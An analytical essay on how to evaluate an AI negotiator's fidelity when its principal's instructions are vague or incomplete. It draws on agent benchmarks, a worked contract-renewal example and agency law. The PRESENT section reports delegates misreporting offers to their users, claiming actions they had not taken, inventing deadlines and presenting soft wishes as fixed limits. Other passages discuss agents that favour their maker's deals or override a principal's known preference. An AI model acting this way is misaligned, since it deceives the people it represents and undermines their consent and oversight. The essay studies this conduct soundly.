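# Judging an AI negotiator's fidelity when its principal's preferences are vague or incomplete

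## What has to be judged, and why the instructions do not settle it

An AI negotiator is a program, now usually running on a large language model, that bargains with another party for a person or organisation. Its fidelity is the degree to which it advances what that person or organisation wants, or would want. Fidelity is hard to measure because people almost never tell their negotiators exactly what every possible deal is worth to them. Lawyers, estate agents and union officials have always had to work without this information, and AI systems now do too, often with only a few sentences of instruction.

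The principal is the person or organisation being represented in the negotiation. The delegate is the AI system that negotiates for them, with the power to propose or accept terms, and the counterparty is the other side, human or AI. The mandate is everything the principal has told the delegate to seek, avoid or ask about, including any limits. Economists would call the delegate an "agent", but as Korinek and Balwit (2022) point out in *Aligned with Whom?*, that word also covers anything usefully described as pursuing a goal, which includes the counterparty.

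The remaining terms come from bargaining theory. A party's reservation value is the worst terms it would accept rather than walk away. The bargaining range is the set of deals that both parties would prefer to walking away. If a seller will take no less than $200 for a bicycle and a buyer will pay no more than $260, the range runs from $200 to $260, and haggling determines the price within it. A utility function gives each possible deal a number showing how much the principal values it. If only the price is being negotiated, the price itself can often serve as that number. Once a deal also covers dates, rights and duties, somebody has to decide how much of one makes up for a loss of another.

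### What delegates negotiate, and on how little

Businesses were the first to use AI negotiators. In July 2026, PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) described AI agents that already negotiate supplier contracts and close deals at scale, while their owners are still working out how much authority to give them. Car buyers can also buy automated negotiation with dealers from CarEdge, whose head Kern (2026) interviewed in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*. Broader consumer use is still being planned. In October, the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relaying a Financial Times story in *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), reported that AI companies were considering agents that would haggle over prices, settle customer-service disputes and seek better pay for their users. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was weighing how often such an agent should check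 back with its user, and had explored having the user sign a document that sets out the task and the rules.

The best-documented case so far is Anthropic's small *Project Deal* (2026), in which Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they would sell, what they would buy and at what price. Each employee then got a Claude delegate with instructions drawn from the interview. For a week the delegates traded their principals' real belongings with one another without being able to consult them. (Anthropic adds that it does not think people should deploy agents like this in the real world.) The delegates struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. One bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had guessed his taste exactly, but he would probably never have made the purchase himself.

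A follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), measured how much a short conversation conveys about a person's preferences. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and sent a delegate to trade for them. They also privately ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared each delegate's ranking with its principal's. The two agreed on 61% of pairs. That may be surprisingly good for five minutes, as Anthropic says, but random rankings would agree on about 50%. According to Anthropic, the delegates traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about the people they represented. A contract with a dozen clauses involves far more preferences that a delegate may not know.

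Longer interviews would help, up to a point. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in a chapter on the economics of AI agents, describe users as trading the quality of a decision against the effort saved by delegating it. Spelling out one's wishes on every clause takes effort, and a principal who had to do it might as well negotiate in person. So mandates will probably stay short, even as delegates get better at bargaining.

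### Vague, incomplete and unformed preferences

A short mandate can fall short in several ways, and it matters which, because they call for different remedies.

A preference is vague when the principal has stated it imprecisely. "A fair price" and "fairly quickly" are vague about the amount, while "I'd rather not travel" is vague about strength, since it might be a mild wish or a condition of the whole deal. Delegates can get the strength wrong. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), a study of negotiating agents, has a category for "preference hardening", in which the agent presents its user's soft preference or fallback to the other side as an absolute limit. This may be a useful bluff, but it may also prevent a deal the user would have been glad to have.

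A principal's preferences can be incomplete in two ways that look alike from outside. In the common one, the principal has a preference but the mandate leaves it out. The benchmark *AcCoRD* (2026), which tests AI shopping and travel assistants on simulated customers, gives the example of someone who wants running shoes but does not mention a size until the assistant asks, so one question is enough to fill the gap. In the other, the principal cannot rank two deals even when asked. Someone choosing between a well-paid job abroad and a modest one near elderly parents, for example, may find neither better. If they were merely indifferent, an extra $100 a year on one side would decide it. Often it does not, which indicates that they have no ranking of the two. Korinek and Balwit note that preferences can be represented by a utility function only if they meet several technical conditions, including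 completeness, the ability to rank any two outcomes. Questioning this principal therefore cannot recover a utility function, because none exists.

A preference is unformed when the principal has not yet made up their mind. *AcCoRD* describes a shopper who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates in running shoes but wants them once the assistant mentions a shoe that has them. Asking the shopper beforehand what features they wanted would not have revealed this preference. *Beyond expert users* (2026) goes further and treats preferences as built during the conversation, through the questions, examples and explanations the agent chooses to offer. If that is right, fidelity is hard to evaluate, because an agent that helps its principal decide what to want also helps set the standard for its own work, and different examples might have led to a different standard.

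Fidelity is easy to judge when a delegate breaks a plain instruction. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a simulated iPhone sale in which the buyer had a budget of $500 and the buyer's agent agreed to pay $900. Korinek and Balwit split delegation into steps: the principal works out their goals, the principal conveys them to the agent, and the agent turns them into actions. The iPhone buyer's agent failed at the last step, and its instructions are enough to show that. Unformed preferences cause problems at the first step, and unmentioned ones usually at the second. In those cases, a delegate can follow every instruction it received and still make a bad deal.

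### The score that needs a utility function

Where an evaluator does know the principal's utility function, scoring a negotiation is arithmetic. Take the value of the deal the delegate signed, subtract the value of having no deal, and divide by the same difference for the best deal available:

score = (value of signed deal − value of no deal) ÷ (value of best deal − value of no deal)

A delegate that did no better than walking away gets 0, and one that found the best deal gets 1.

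More elaborate measures rest on the same knowledge. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, model several principals who each hand a decision to a machine agent, and they separate how capable the agent is from how well its preferences match its principal's. To measure the match they start with two utility functions, the principal's (û) and the agent's (u). Adding a constant to a utility function, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves the preferences behind it unchanged, so they first shift and rescale both functions into a standard form. Then they take the distance m between the two and compute

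alignment = 1 − ½ · m(û − u)

which comes to 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones. The separation is useful, since a clumsy delegate with the right aims and a skilled one with the wrong aims can land on the same poor deal. But û has to come from somewhere. Sourbut and colleagues show that one can estimate their measures from limited observations, and a principal with a long record of past contracts might supply enough of them. One negotiation on a two-line mandate supplies hardly any.

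Benchmarks avoid the gap by using an invented principal. In *AcCoRD* a language model plays the customer from a script that lists every preference, and the main score is the share of those preferences that the purchase or booking satisfies, provided it meets the basic goal. Even the preferences that are supposed to form during the conversation are in the script from the start, with a note to reveal them only if the assistant brings up the feature. This is a sensible way to compare models. The strongest of the five tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since superseded several times, satisfied every preference in fewer than 30% of cases. But the method depends on having a complete list of preferences written in advance, which a real principal does not provide.

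*Project Deal* gives some reason for caution about skipping the function and asking the principal afterwards whether they are happy. Anthropic ran its market four times in parallel, and in two of the runs it randomly assigned people to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, or a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold the same items for $3.64 more on average, in a market where the median price was $12. It sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Yet participants rated the fairness of the deals almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of those runs and Haiku in the other, and 11 of them preferred the results of their Haiku run.

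Anthropic takes this to mean that people with weaker delegates may not notice they are losing out. That is surely correct for the bike, but less obviously so for the 11. Some of them may have ended up with things they liked better at slightly worse prices, in which case their ranking was right and the price comparison was irrelevant. To tell whether they had missed a loss or preferred what they got, Anthropic would have needed their utility functions, which it did not have either.

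### What to compare the work with instead

An evaluator without the principal's utility function needs another baseline for fidelity, meaning an outcome or a way of behaving to compare with the delegate's work. One candidate is the mandate as interpreted under agency law, the body of rules for people who act on others' behalf. Others are the deal the principal would have reached alone, the deal a competent expert would have reached for them, and the deal they would approve after learning the facts and thinking it over. An evaluator can also score the deal under every utility function that fits what the principal has said and done, or judge the delegate's behavior instead of the deal. These candidates differ most over preferences the principal never stated, as a single case can show.

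### A designer's contract renewal

A freelance designer works 1,000 hours a year for a studio at $80 an hour. The studio pays her after 30 days and lets her show the work in her portfolio. The contract is due for renewal, and she tells her delegate, "Get me a better rate, and soon." If the talks fail, the present terms continue. Three deals are possible.

| Deal | Hourly rate | Payment after | Portfolio rights | Value to her, in dollars an hour above present terms |
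|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $92 | 60 days | lost | 12 − a − p |
| B | $86 | 30 days | kept | 6 |
| C | $84 | 15 days | kept | 4 + a/2 |

The last column follows from a simple formula:

value = (rate − 80) − a × (extra days' wait ÷ 30) − p if she loses the rights

Here a is what each extra 30 days' wait for payment costs her, and p is what losing the portfolio rights costs her, both in dollars an hour. At 1,000 hours a year, a p of 5 means she would give up $5,000 a year to keep showing the work. Deal C pays her 15 days sooner than now, so the formula adds a/2. The formula simplifies her preferences by treating a second month's delay as no worse than the first. It also assumes that a and p have definite values, which they may not if she has never considered what her portfolio is worth.

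She has stated neither number. Her seven-word instruction has all the problems described above. "Better" does not specify an amount, and "soon" could refer to how fast the talks end, when the new rate starts or when the money arrives. She does not mention portfolio rights and may not have thought about them.

The one thing she plainly asked for is a better rate, so an evaluator might decide to count only that. This sets a and p to zero. Deal A is then worth $12 an hour to her, B $6 and C $4, or $12,000, $6,000 and $4,000 a year. A delegate that signed B would score 0.5, because B is worth half as much as A, the best deal.

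Suppose that waiting costs her nothing but losing the rights costs her $7 an hour. A drops to $5, B becomes the best deal on offer, and the delegate that signed B scores 1, though its messages, its concessions and the contract are the same as before. Her reservation value also helps less than it seems to. She can always fall back on the present terms, worth zero on this scale, but whether deal A is better than that depends on a and p. If they add up to more than 12, deal A, which has the highest rate, lies outside the bargaining range, and she would do better to let the talks fail than to sign it.

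## Record what the principal said and sort what is missing

The delegate could probably have found out some of what the designer left out of her instruction. For example, she may know exactly how long she can wait for payment, and her old invoices may show it. Before picking a baseline, an evaluator should work out what the delegate knew, what it could have inferred and what only the designer could have told it. A careful delegate does the same at the start of the job and keeps the notes.

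### Collecting the evidence

Evidence of what a principal wants comes from their own words, the limits they set, the deals they have made before, and their corrections to drafts or offers. Past deals can mislead because they show what someone accepted at the time, perhaps in a bad month. Corrections are often the most useful because each one shows where the delegate guessed wrong. Every item needs a date, since the delegate should answer only for what it knew when it acted. If the designer says after the signing that she hates waiting for her money, the deal looks worse, but the delegate didn't know that when it agreed to the terms.

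The notes should also show who first proposed each item. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, describe an assistant that offers to decline all future sales pitches. The user moves on without answering. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant's memory holds its own suggestion as if it were the user's instruction. To test for this error, the researchers gave assistants pairs of histories that differed only in whether the user had accepted such a proposal. An assistant passed a pair if it acted on the accepted proposal and checked with the user about the ignored one. The best combination of model and memory system passed 23% of pairs. Giving assistants more of the old proposals mostly lowered their scores, but when the researchers also labelled each proposal as accepted or not, one model's score rose from 9% to 34%.

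A preference is also different from a permission, as Chen and colleagues point out. Disliking sales pitches is not the same as telling an assistant to reject them. A designer who complains about late payment has not agreed to give up $2 an hour to get her money sooner.

### Sorting the terms

The next step is to list every term that could decide the deal. The list should come from the existing contract, the counterparty's draft and ordinary practice in the trade, because a list drawn from the mandate would leave out the terms the principal forgot. Each term is then marked as stated, inferable or missing. A term is inferable if the evidence supports one reading strongly enough that a sensible person would not ask. Some terms need two marks, such as when the principal has stated the direction ("a better rate") but not the amount.

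Terms can be missing for at least five reasons, and the reason determines what the delegate may do.

| Why the term is missing | The principal's position | What the delegate may do |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Has a definite wish and has not mentioned it | Ask directly |
| Taken for granted | Thinks it too obvious to mention | Infer it and protect it; ask before giving it up |
| Flexible | Has a wish but would trade it for something else | Trade it in small amounts; ask before a large trade |
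| Dependent on what is on offer | Cannot choose until the real options are known | Wait for offers, then return with them |
| Not yet formed | Has never considered the matter | Inform, with examples or an explanation, then ask |

If the delegate cannot settle a term in any of these ways, and signing would be hard to undo, it should stop without signing. Some cases fit more than one category. A principal may also withhold something on purpose, such as a reservation value they fear the delegate might leak. In that case the delegate may ask once but should not press.

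Delegates often miss what people take for granted. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, wrote 205 simulated requests, each with an unstated requirement that an assistant could discover by looking around. In one, the user asks the assistant to forward a project's email thread to a new vendor, but the thread contains internal comments on pricing strategy that the vendor shouldn't see. The best of 16 models met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios. This overstates how often models fail, because the researchers discarded any scenario that every leading model passed. Still, a negotiator that forwarded its side's pricing notes to the counterparty would be making a serious mistake, even if no instruction forbade it.

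### How well assistants handle each kind of gap

*AcCoRD*, the benchmark with simulated customers, covers the other four causes under different names. A "hard underspecified" preference is one the customer withholds until the assistant asks. A "soft" one is flexible. An "unachievable" one depends on what is on offer. For example, a customer wants a hotel under $300 a night and agrees to go to $400 only after hearing that none exists. A "triggered" one forms mid-conversation, like the wish for carbon-fibre plates.

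The test has 100 shopping tasks, over a catalogue of more than a million products, and 100 travel tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the five models scored between 0.71 and 0.80 on withheld preferences in shopping, between 0.61 and 0.82 on unachievable ones, and between 0.09 and 0.23 on triggered ones. They scored highest on flexible preferences, at 0.87 or more, partly because an assistant earns partial credit even when it fails to satisfy one. In travel the models did much better on triggered preferences (0.38 to 0.66) and worse on unachievable ones (0.42 to 0.61). The triggered scores may be higher because each booking has only about 14 options, so an assistant that lists a few will mention most of the features that matter.

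The researchers also tried making each model declare, before every step, whether it had any doubt to raise with the customer. The strongest models hardly changed. The weakest, Llama 3.1 70B, asked so many questions in the travel tasks that its completion rate there fell from 95.7% to 22.5%. All five models are now old, but a principal who writes "ask me if you're unsure" into a mandate should not assume that the instruction is enough.

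A principal who has not yet formed a preference needs examples or an explanation, not just a question. *Beyond expert users* borrows a distinction from the economics of information to separate these cases. People can state a preference about some features, such as price, as soon as someone asks. For others, such as the cut of a neckline, they need to see examples. For a third group, such as viscose against lyocell, they need an explanation first. In a small study, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater and answered questions about ten features, with the option of requesting examples or an explanation instead. Every participant requested one or the other at least once. People then stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. The same feature fell into different groups for different people, so a delegate cannot sort a contract's clauses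 once and reuse the result for every principal. It can find out by asking, because a principal who answers "what would that mean for me?" needs an explanation.

The same researchers built a benchmark, CoShop, on this model. An assistant talks with a simulated shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalogue of clothes, films or books, and recommends five items. The shopper picks one, judging only by the features they have formed a view on by then. Each simulated shopper is based on a real customer, and the assistant succeeds if the pick matches the item that customer bought or rated highly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it had the full list of preferences from the start, and 27.6% of the time when it had to draw them out in conversation. No model passed 56% on any catalogue. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time with shoppers who could answer any question, and 27.7% with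 shoppers who needed examples or explanations for some features. None of the models volunteered explanations of technical features.

*Beyond expert users* also found that giving two of the models a shopper's past purchases did not help. On clothes, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate fell from 42% to 34%, though with only 100 shoppers the drop could be chance. Replacing that model's descriptions of example items with complete ones did help, raising its average success rate from 36% to 46%. For a negotiator, this suggests that a principal's old contracts are a poor substitute for showing them the draft clause and explaining what it does. However, CoShop, like *AcCoRD*, fixes the right answer in advance.

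### Does a principal in the loop get a better deal?

Unlike a shopping assistant, which only searches, a delegate also has an opponent. The largest test of consultation in bargaining is PRESENT, the October 2026 experiment reported in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*. Eight models played seven games, for a total of 11,200 runs. In three games they haggled over a single good, a used car or a bicycle. In the other four they split $100, agreed an engineer's contract, divided camping supplies, or divided books, hats and balls.

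In the baseline, each delegate had its principal's full preferences in writing, and no user took part. In the main comparison, one side had a user, played by another language model, who alone knew the preferences. This user briefed the delegate at the start, answered its questions and had to approve the final deal. The researchers also tried a user who withdrew after briefing the delegate, and a passive one who only gave replies like "I'll leave it to you".

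| User | Change in payout | Runs with misconduct toward the user | Runs with misconduct toward the counterparty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (baseline) | not possible | 2.6% |
| Passive | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Opening consultation only | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Active throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

The 13.7% gain probably came from the user's coaching. The user cannot have helped by filling gaps, because the delegates without a user already had the full preferences, so the figure does not measure the value of asking. Delegates with an active user made 5.0 offers on average, compared with 2.9 for those without one, and they conceded in smaller steps. The gains were largest when the parties bargained over one number, at 35.8% for the single good and 25.9% for the $100 split. In the two games about dividing several kinds of goods, where a negotiator profits by finding out who values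 what, the changes were 1.0% and −0.7%, and neither differed significantly from zero. A contract with several clauses resembles those games at least as much as it resembles bargaining over a single price.

Coaching may also matter less with real people. In Project Deal, some employees told their delegates to bargain hard and others asked them to be nice. Anthropic found that sellers who wanted hard bargaining got about $6 more per item, but that almost all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews. The tone of the instruction had no significant effect.

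The active user in PRESENT also made delegates more likely to present a soft wish as a fixed limit. This preference hardening rose from 2.92% of runs without a user to 17.35% with one. In one run, the user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and told the delegate not to invent a stricter limit, but the delegate told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable". Hardening was only weakly correlated with payouts (0.08). The researchers do not count it as misconduct, because a bluff can be a fair bargaining move. But an evaluator can recognise it only if the notes record how strongly the principal meant each wish, as well as the wish itself.

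Most of the behavior counted as misconduct toward the user was misreporting, which occurred in 13.0% of runs. Delegates also claimed to have done things they had not (3.3%) and invented deadlines (2.5%). In one game, a delegate told its user that the other side was offering two hats and a ball, when the offer was only the hats. The user approved. When the real terms came up for confirmation, the delegate blamed the system for the discrepancy, and the user refused the deal. Misconduct rates ranged from 1.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Misconduct had no measurable effect on payouts.

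In a follow-up with four of the models, removing the final consent step cut misconduct toward the user from 13.4% to 4.3% of runs, probably because the delegate has to describe the deal at that step. Letting the user read the whole negotiation did not reduce misconduct. So a "yes" in the record counts as evidence of what the principal wants only once the evaluator has compared what the delegate told the principal with the actual offers.

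### What asking costs

A busy principal may take days to answer a question. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that can search old records for the missing fact, ask its human, or carry on with work that does not depend on the answer. The model has separate penalties for interrupting the human, for the time the human spends answering, and for delay. In this model, an agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, because the answer can arrive while it works. The agent can also withdraw a question if it finds the answer first, which saves the human from answering but not from the interruption.

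Some questions also need to be asked early to be useful. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a piece of information from office and coding tasks and supplied it later. On one set of tasks, models that learned the goal a tenth of the way through succeeded at least once in three tries 78% of the time, against 40% if they never learned it. By 70% of the way through, learning the goal no longer helped. Missing input data stayed useful until about halfway, and supplying it very late was worse than not supplying it at all. They did not test negotiation, but the same probably applies there, since a delegate cannot easily take back an offer it made on a wrong assumption.

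Principals also tire of questions, especially pointless ones. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions in CoShop asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, concludes that a good question must affect the result and be answerable by the user. A model trained on those two criteria matched GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that asks only when the answer should improve the outcome. On household planning tasks, it satisfied preferences better than a model trained to ask, with a fifth as many questions. It often did not ask when the user could easily correct the assistant afterwards, but a signed contract is rarely that easy to correct.

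A less obvious drawback of asking questions is that people who have answered them check the result less. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people recommendations on everyday decisions such as renting a flat, and some recommendations broke a requirement in the person's brief. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. They spent 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, while the others spent 81, and they accepted 52% of the faulty ones unchanged, compared with 39% for the others. They were most likely to accept a fault when it concerned something the questions had touched on. They also accepted more of the sound recommendations, so some of the extra trust did no harm. Still, a designer who has just told her delegate how fast she needs to be paid may read the payment clause less closely than the rest.

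Finally, the wording of a question can influence the answer. The same person may well give different answers to "Would you give up your portfolio rights for $12 an hour more?" and "What would the studio have to pay you to stop showing this work?"

### The designer's instruction, sorted

Her mandate was "Get me a better rate, and soon." With the present contract beside it, the terms sort like this:

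| Term | What the record holds | Likely reason it is missing | What the delegate may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly rate | Higher than $80; no amount | Depends on what the studio offers | Push for more and wait for figures |
| What "soon" refers to | One word | Withheld | Ask before the first offer |
| Time to payment | 30 days now | Withheld, perhaps inferable | Check past deals, then ask |
| Portfolio rights | She has them now | Taken for granted or not yet formed | Keep them; explain and ask before trading |

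Past deals might help estimate how much she values earlier payment. Suppose she once offered another client 2% off for paying 15 days early. On an $80 rate that is $1.60 an hour, so being paid 15 days early was worth at least that much to her, and a, the cost of each extra 30 days' wait, was at least $3.20. If the client had suggested the discount and she had never replied, it would not be evidence of her preference. If a is $3.20, deal A is worth 8.80 − p, and it beats deal B's $6 only if p, the value she places on the portfolio rights, is less than $2.80 an hour.

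So the delegate should ask its principal about her portfolio, though perhaps not on the first day. If the studio never brings up the rights, the delegate doesn't need to bother her with the question. Once the studio asks for them, the delegate can show her the actual clause and explain that accepting it would stop her from using this work to win other clients. It should do this before hinting to the studio that the rights are for sale.

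If she does not reply, the delegate should not sign deal A. Her current terms continue in the meantime, so at about 19 hours a week, each week's delay costs her only about $115 compared with deal B. Deal B raises the rate and changes nothing else, so it gives up nothing she might care about but hasn't mentioned.

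## Read the instructions as agency law would

For centuries, when principals have complained that a broker or an estate agent went too far, courts have had to work out what short instructions allowed, including on matters they never mentioned. Courts do this under agency law, where "agent" means a person or company that has agreed to act for a principal and under the principal's control. The most authoritative summary of the American rules is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which is not a statute but which courts often follow. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains most of the sections relevant to vague instructions.

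An evaluator can use these rules without knowing the principal's utility function. The baseline for fidelity is what a reasonable agent, knowing what the delegate knew, would have understood the principal to want.

### The test for what an agent may do

"Actual authority" is an agent's legal permission to act. Under section 2.01, an agent has it if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants the act done, based on what the principal has said or otherwise conveyed. The belief must be sincere as well as reasonable, so an agent who knows that the principal would hate a deal has no authority to sign it, even if the wording of the instructions would allow it.

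Under Section 2.02, an agent may do what the principal named or implied, and also whatever is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". In an example from Open Casebook's *Agency* (2024), an agent told to drive a package across the country may buy fuel on the principal's behalf but not a gaming system.

If the words are unclear, the agent must use the principal's meaning when the agent knows it. Otherwise the agent must read the words as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context, anything else the agent has notice of, and the duty of loyalty. If the designer once wrote to her delegate that by "soon" she always means "before my rent is due", the delegate can't treat "soon" as a remark about how quickly to finish the talks. Her explanation doesn't count if she gives it only after the signing.

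Implied authority is narrower than it may look, as two Restatement illustrations reproduced by Open Casebook show. In one, a family authorises its head to settle a lawsuit with a man who cuts timber on the family's land. That authority alone does not let her give him the land. In the other, a photographer's business manager may endorse and deposit cheques from publishers, and she understands that her authority stops there. A magazine sends a cheque with a line printed on the back, under which endorsing it releases all claims against the magazine. Although the photographer hired her to endorse cheques, she has no authority to give up his claims by endorsing this one.

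Under section 3.09, authority also ends when the agent should reasonably conclude from new circumstances that the principal would no longer agree. If the designer's delegate learns during the talks that the studio has stopped paying its other freelancers, "get me a better rate" no longer authorizes it to sign.

### Horses, cobras and the wrong buyer

Deborah DeMott, a law professor who was the Restatement's Reporter, or chief drafter, has also written about how agents should read instructions. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) reports her point that principals are sometimes vague on purpose. They may trust the agent's training to produce a better decision when the time comes, or see no way to list every contingency. Three of her cases show how the test applies to such instructions.

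A faithful reading of an instruction can sometimes depart from its explicit words. Suppose an owner tells an agent, "Buy no more horses," and then a horse dies. Taken literally, the instruction forbids a replacement. If the owner gave it because the stable was full, the owner may well want a replacement, since that would only restore the earlier number. If the owner gave it because money was short, a replacement is just what the owner was trying to prevent. The agent has to work out the reason from the circumstances, and an agent who can't tell should ask.

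In another case, the principal gives an agent $100,000 to spend "as you see fit", and the agent buys cobras, knowing that the principal has always refused to have them. The purchase is outside the agent's authority even if the cobras were a bargain, because the agent's knowledge of the principal's wishes overrides the general phrase. This rule could be demanding for an AI delegate. One that can search ten years of its principal's email arguably has notice of far more refusals than any human agent would, so evaluators should hold delegates with wider access to the principal's records to a higher standard.

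The hardest case is an agent who, without any greed, sells to a buyer the principal liked less because the agent sincerely believes this is better for the principal. DeMott asks whether an agent may ignore a known preference that makes no difference to the principal's finances and that the agent thinks misguided. The test in section 2.02 is what the agent understands the principal to want, and this agent understood it. That counts against the agent even though one could argue that the principal hired the agent for this kind of judgment. An agent who thinks the principal is making a mistake can say so before the sale. Under the same test, if the designer had said that she wanted to keep showing her work for sentimental reasons, her delegate could not trade that away on the ground that $12 an hour is worth more.

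### Obedience, loyalty and care

Besides limiting an agent's authority, the law imposes duties on the agent, and three of them affect how an agent should handle a gap.

Under section 8.09, obedience means staying within actual authority and following lawful instructions. Authority includes what a reasonable agent would infer, so an agent doesn't always have to stop when instructions leave a gap. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a principal who wants a document sent overnight to arrive by 10 a.m., for up to $100, but hasn't named a carrier. If UPS charges $95 and the Postal Service $75, an agent who has heard about recent problems with the mail may reasonably pick UPS. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded a stated limit and may have to pay the extra $50.

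Under sections 8.01 to 8.06, loyalty means acting for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. The agent may not take a benefit from a third party, deal with the principal on behalf of the other side, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or secrets for anyone else's purposes. So an agent may not use an unclear instruction to benefit itself or a third party without the principal's consent. Riedl and Desai describe an AI shopping agent whose user wants an item for less than $500. It finds one at $425 but buys another at $450 because the agent's maker has an arrangement with the seller. The purchase is within the user's limit, and the user may never learn about the cheaper offer.

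A conflict of interest is a breach even if it doesn't harm the principal. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, gives the example of a trustee who puts trust money into a venture from which she profits. She is in breach even if the venture succeeds, because the principal is entitled to a decision made on grounds other than her profit. An evaluator therefore can't establish loyalty from the deal alone. A loyal delegate and one whose maker earns a commission from the studio could both agree to the same $86 rate for the designer.

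Section 8.08 requires an agent to act with the care, competence and diligence normal among agents in similar circumstances. An agent who claims special skill must perform like someone who has it. When the instructions leave a gap, a careful agent looks for the missing information and reads the clauses the principal never mentioned. An obedient, loyal agent can still fall short of this standard, for instance by accepting the first offer without trying for more. Section 8.11 adds a related duty to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts the principal would want to know.

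The standard of care depends on which agents an AI delegate is compared with. If the "similar agents" are other AI delegates, a delegate can meet the standard while being as careless as the rest of the market. Human professionals seem the fairer comparison when a company advertises its delegate as an expert negotiator, since the rule on claimed skill would also apply to a human agent who made that claim.

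### Consent beforehand and ratification afterwards

A principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, but section 8.06 sets conditions. In seeking consent, the agent must act in good faith, deal fairly and disclose every material fact it knows or should know, unless the principal already knows the fact or doesn't want to know it. The consent must also cover a specific act, or a type of act that could be expected in the ordinary course of the job. A delegate that misdescribes the offer it wants approved, as some did in the PRESENT experiment, doesn't get valid consent. A general instruction such as "I'll leave it to you" doesn't permit a secret commission either.

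The same section applies when one agent acts for both sides of a deal. The agent must tell each principal about the other and disclose any other facts that would reasonably affect their judgment. One company's model may often bargain on both sides of a deal, as Claude did in *Project Deal*. Whether two copies of a model count as one agent is an open question, but the principals would surely want to know that the same model represents them both.

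If an agent signs a deal without authority, the principal can still adopt it through ratification (Restatement, sections 4.01 to 4.08). The principal may ratify by saying so or by conduct that reasonably implies it, such as knowingly keeping the benefits. The deal then has the same effect as if the agent had had authority from the start. The principal must know the material facts and must take the whole deal or none of it. If the designer's delegate signs deal A without authority, the designer can't ratify the $92 rate and reject the loss of her portfolio rights.

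Ratification is weak evidence of fidelity. A principal may adopt a bad deal because refusing it would now leave them worse off, for example if the studio would take offense and hire someone else. Under section 4.02 of the Restatement, an agent can't rely on a ratification that the principal gave to avoid a loss. So an evaluator who finds that the designer kept deal A still has to ask why she kept it and, separately, whether she would approve of it after learning the facts and thinking it over.

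### A range of acceptable deals

An agent's reasonable reading can be wrong without being a breach. If the agent in the horse case has good grounds to think the stable was full and buys a replacement, the owner who was really short of money has no complaint under section 2.02. Another agent with the same information might reasonably have bought nothing. The overnight-mail agent could also have chosen either carrier. The law therefore gives an evaluator a range of permitted conduct but doesn't rank the choices within it.

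The range also grows as the instructions get vaguer. A principal who says "as you see fit" has forbidden very little, so the agent can hardly disobey. The duties of loyalty and care still give the principal some protection, but a loyal and competent agent may still pick an option the principal would have ranked third.

This leniency makes sense in a lawsuit, because an agent who had to pay for every honest misreading would demand detailed instructions or refuse the work. An evaluator comparing two delegates has no damages to award, so it has no reason to be equally lenient. The legal test is better at identifying deals a delegate should not have signed than at choosing among the others.

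The test also needs some adapting for software, because it depends on what an agent knows and believes. Kolt notes that finding out what an AI system "knows" is an unsolved scientific problem. An evaluator can instead count as known whatever the delegate's instructions, memory and documents contained when it acted, provided that the memory doesn't record the delegate's own suggestions as the principal's wishes.

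### Who owes these duties when the agent is software

Under current American law, probably nobody automatically owes an agent's duties when an AI negotiates for someone. A comment to section 1.04 of the Restatement, which Kolt quotes, treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", so a program can be neither a principal nor an agent. Kolt calls this the apparent consensus, but adds that several scholars dispute it and that the words "at present" in the comment leave room for a different rule later. Under one proposed compromise, the case for applying agency law gets stronger as programs become more autonomous.

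If a delegate is only its user's instrument, the user may be bound by its mistakes. Air Canada had to compensate a passenger after its customer-service chatbot promised a fare reduction that the airline didn't offer. By the same reasoning, the studio could probably hold the designer to deal A even though her delegate had misread her. She could at least claim her losses from a human agent, but a program has no money, so someone else would have to owe her an agent's duties.

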